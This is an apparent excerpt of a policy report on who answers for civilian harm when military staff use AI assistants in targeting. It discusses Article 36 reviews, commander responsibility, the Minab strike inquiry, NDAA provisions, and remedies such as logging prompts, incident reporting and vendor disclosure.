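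White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* quotes the Court as "clos[ing] the door" that an earlier decision had left open. The clinic families therefore could not use the Alien Tort Statute to sue the maker for aiding an unlawful attack. The ruling does not end ordinary negligence claims or criminal prosecutions. A maker would first have to learn of repeated unlawful strikes, but if it then kept supplying the same system, it would be in a worse legal position than the maker in this case.

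The state probably broke the law most clearly of the five parties, and the two companies are the hardest to hold liable. The families may well win no judgment against anyone.

### Does an assistant need a legal review?

When states study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires them to check whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States is not bound by the article but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

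The case against reviewing an assistant is that it produces text and doesn't directly cause harm as a weapon does. Staff also plan attacks with maps, radios and word processors, which no state reviews. A review might also achieve little, because the question is whether the law would forbid using the tool, and one with so many lawful uses would nearly always pass.

The case for a review depends mainly on the word "method", which concerns how forces fight. If a headquarters routinely strikes sites that an assistant has ranked, this practice may affect civilians more than a new type of bomb would. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that Article 36 reviews should extend to AI decision-support systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to such reviews, also interprets the duty broadly to include the ways forces use a weapon.

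The second answer is better if lawyers review the procedure rather than the product, since they would gain little from deciding whether ChatGPT is lawful. Where analysts have a standing procedure for building target files from summaries, lawyers could ask how often a summary omits a building's protected status and who has to open the originals. In the clinic case, such a review might have produced the rule that the analyst lacked.

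Such a review depends on the military adopting the procedure at a definite point, which doesn't happen with informal support. If the officer with the radar sites starts asking an assistant for rankings and her colleagues copy her, a method of warfare may develop without anybody deciding to adopt it.

### Is the commander already fully responsible?

Many officers would deny that the clinic case has any responsibility gap. The Air Force Times reported that retired Lt. Gen. Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel in March 2026 that some commander will always have to answer for a lethal strike, and that neither the software nor its programmers will. On this view, relying on a summary is the commander's choice, whether a captain or a language model wrote it. Commanders have always answered for their staffs' mistakes. Spreading blame to software companies could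 even make strikes less careful, because a commander who can blame a supplier has less reason to ask hard questions.

This view is a good answer to Matthias and Sparrow because, as long as a person decides whether to attack, somebody has the authority to refuse, and the responsibility gap they describe does not arise. It also explains why an assistant's error should not excuse a commander who gave staff no time to check.

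Gibson predicted that somebody will answer for a strike, and the Minab case tests that prediction. In early March 2026, 46 Democratic senators asked the Pentagon to explain the strike, and more than 120 House Democrats did the same on March 12. The House members' questions, as quoted in the Air Force Times, included whether the military used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether "a human verif[ied] the accuracy of this target". The Pentagon could answer both questions without disclosing how Maven works. By October 23, nearly eight months after the strike, it had published no findings and named no responsible commander.

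Investigations take time, and the military may have disciplined people privately. It released its findings on the Kunduz hospital attack almost seven months afterward, so the delay over Minab was not extraordinary at first. The reported plan to hold back the results until after an election is harder to defend.

Former officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame" for Minab. They may be right, but "humans" could include the analysts who did not update the record, the managers who accepted an outdated database, the officials who cut the staff who check for civilians, and the commander who approved the list. The commander's formal responsibility largely closes the no-fault gap, because it makes one person answerable whatever happened. It leaves most of the shared-fault gap, because it does not settle how to divide the blame among these people, and all of the proof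 gap, because it does not produce records that would show who knew what.

### Who is watching

#### Staff and testing offices

The Pentagon has fewer people to investigate such cases than it did two years ago, partly because it cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from about 40 staff to nine in 2025. The Air Force Times, citing Politico, puts the cut at about 90 percent and reports that Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one. If that is correct, one person was left to assess reports of civilian deaths from a campaign that struck 13,000 targets.

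Shoker and Dorsey report that Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military services' legal corps during the war with Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions. The Senate committee's defense bill would make that office responsible for confirming that military AI works against an adaptive enemy.

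#### The defense bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act nearly every year, so the act is the most likely route for new rules. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for fiscal year 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The table compares the two committees' texts, which date from May to July.

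| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on the use of force | Names systems for planning, target development and choice of weapons | Covers autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Human responsibility | Procedures to identify the responsible commanders or operators | Commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Records | "Auditability, traceability, and accountability", with the details left to the Pentagon | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
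| Incidents | A reporting program that includes near misses | A repository that includes near misses |

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets out the House's policy section and reporting program. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe the later version, which includes the procedures for identifying commanders, and note that the Senate text is much more detailed. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from a measure by Senator Mark Kelly. In Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), the scholar Zaza Tsotniashvili links it to fears of civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

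The clinic case had a clear decision-maker, so that phrase alone would have changed little. The Senate's requirement to record target-selection data would have helped more, provided it covers a summary in a target file. The House's definition of an incident also helps because it includes AI behavior that could foreseeably have caused significant harm, so it would probably cover the false report on the Chinese ship, although nobody fired a shot.

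Congress had not settled the final rules when the committees finished, and negotiators can drop or rewrite any of these provisions. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8.

Last year's defense act, already in force, requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing AI models and a process for approving uses, as Basumallik and colleagues explain. The framework is due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, are due by January 2028. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but an agent that forty planners use to write target files might not, even though it would be far more dangerous.

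#### The United Nations and the White House

On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to write the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Earlier drafts in these talks described autonomous weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. If negotiators keep that description, the rules will not cover an assistant that gives a person a summary.

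The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers assistants because it explicitly includes decision-support systems. It calls for documentation that defense staff can audit. Dozens of states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding and has no inspectors.

The White House commitments of September 29, 2026 are also voluntary and apply to companies. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could check whether a maker tracks known failures and tells customers about them. But the dropped line about the clinic would appear in the military's records, and none of the announced steps gives auditors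 access to those records.

### Remedies and the gaps they close

| Remedy | Gap it mainly closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping prompts and outputs | Proof | Whether what the record shows was wrong |
| Incident reporting | No-fault, from the second incident onward | Who answers for the first |
| A responsible-AI officer in each unit | Shared-fault | Errors by the companies, and the risk of a scapegoat |
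| Approval by type of question | No-fault | Questions that staff disguise or ask elsewhere |
| Disclosure by vendors | No-fault | Failures that the vendor does not know about |

#### Keeping prompts and outputs

Records should come first, because investigators can't use the other remedies well without them. A useful record of the clinic summary would contain:

- the analyst's question and the documents that the software passed to the model
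- the full answer, the model's version and its settings
- which original reports the analyst opened, and when
- any later edits before the summary entered the target file

The record needs the original summary as well as the question, because asking again may produce a summary that mentions the clinic. It also needs the model's version, because several models can contribute to the same target list. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets struck in the first 96 hours of a recent US operation, and Claude was part of the same platform.

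Storing the records would cost little. If each of GenAI.mil's first 57 million prompts needed 100 kilobytes, about 50 pages of plain text, they would fit on one large hard drive. A stronger objection to keeping them is that staff who fear the records may turn to private phones, which leave no record at the unit. Restricting access to investigators and lawyers would reduce that risk.

Records can also be falsely reassuring. According to the Air Force Times, Maven uses Claude to draft legal justifications for strikes. An investigator who finds one of these drafts in a file cannot take it as proof that a lawyer considered the target.

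#### Incident reporting

The first time an assistant's summary omits a clinic, the commander may honestly not have known that this could happen, which would make the accident excusable. If the incident is reported and the military circulates a warning, the next commander should have known, so a similar accident would be foreseeable.

The House bill tries to encourage reports by protecting people who make them in good faith, as aviation safety programs do. An analyst who is safe from punishment will say more, but families who want someone to answer for a death may see the protection as an amnesty. The bill sensibly limits the protection to punishment by the department based on the report alone, and prosecutors could still use the saved prompts. The program would also give officials access to logs and model information, which connects it to the first remedy.

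#### Responsible-AI officers

A unit could appoint one officer to decide how staff may use assistants, check samples of the answers, and stop uses that go wrong. If nobody had checked the summaries in the clinic case, that officer would have to explain why. Giving the duty to a named person would reduce the shared-fault gap.

The officer would need time and authority. Giving the title to a captain who already has three other jobs would mostly create another person to blame for failures they had little control over. Appointing one officer for every 1,000 people who have tried GenAI.mil would require about 1,700 officers, far more than the civilian-harm center ever employed.

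#### Approval by type of question

The Pentagon could approve assistants for specific tasks, such as translating a press article or summarizing a supply report, and require separate evidence before approving them to rank targets. An official who approved summaries for target files would then be answerable for that choice, even if the analyst and the commander had each acted reasonably. The Pentagon could make these approvals through the process that Congress ordered last year.

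Such approvals are hard to enforce because a question's wording may not show its purpose. "Which sites matter most?" could be about a repair schedule or a bombing plan. Controlling where answers go would be easier. A platform could block users from attaching an assistant's text to a target file unless the use has approval and someone has opened the sources. However, an officer could still read a ranking on one screen and type it into another.

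Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly as AI improves. Approvals that expire would help, and would also require a new review of a model that has changed.

#### Disclosure by vendors

A model's maker may have test results showing that the model's summaries often drop single lines from long documents. If the maker tells the Pentagon, staff can check for that failure, and the official who approves the use can no longer claim ignorance. *Boyle* gives makers a reason to disclose such problems, even though they may worry that warnings will help plaintiffs, because a supplier who stays silent about a known danger loses the government contractor defense. The Pentagon would then have to pass the warning on to the analyst, who decides whether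 to open report 38.
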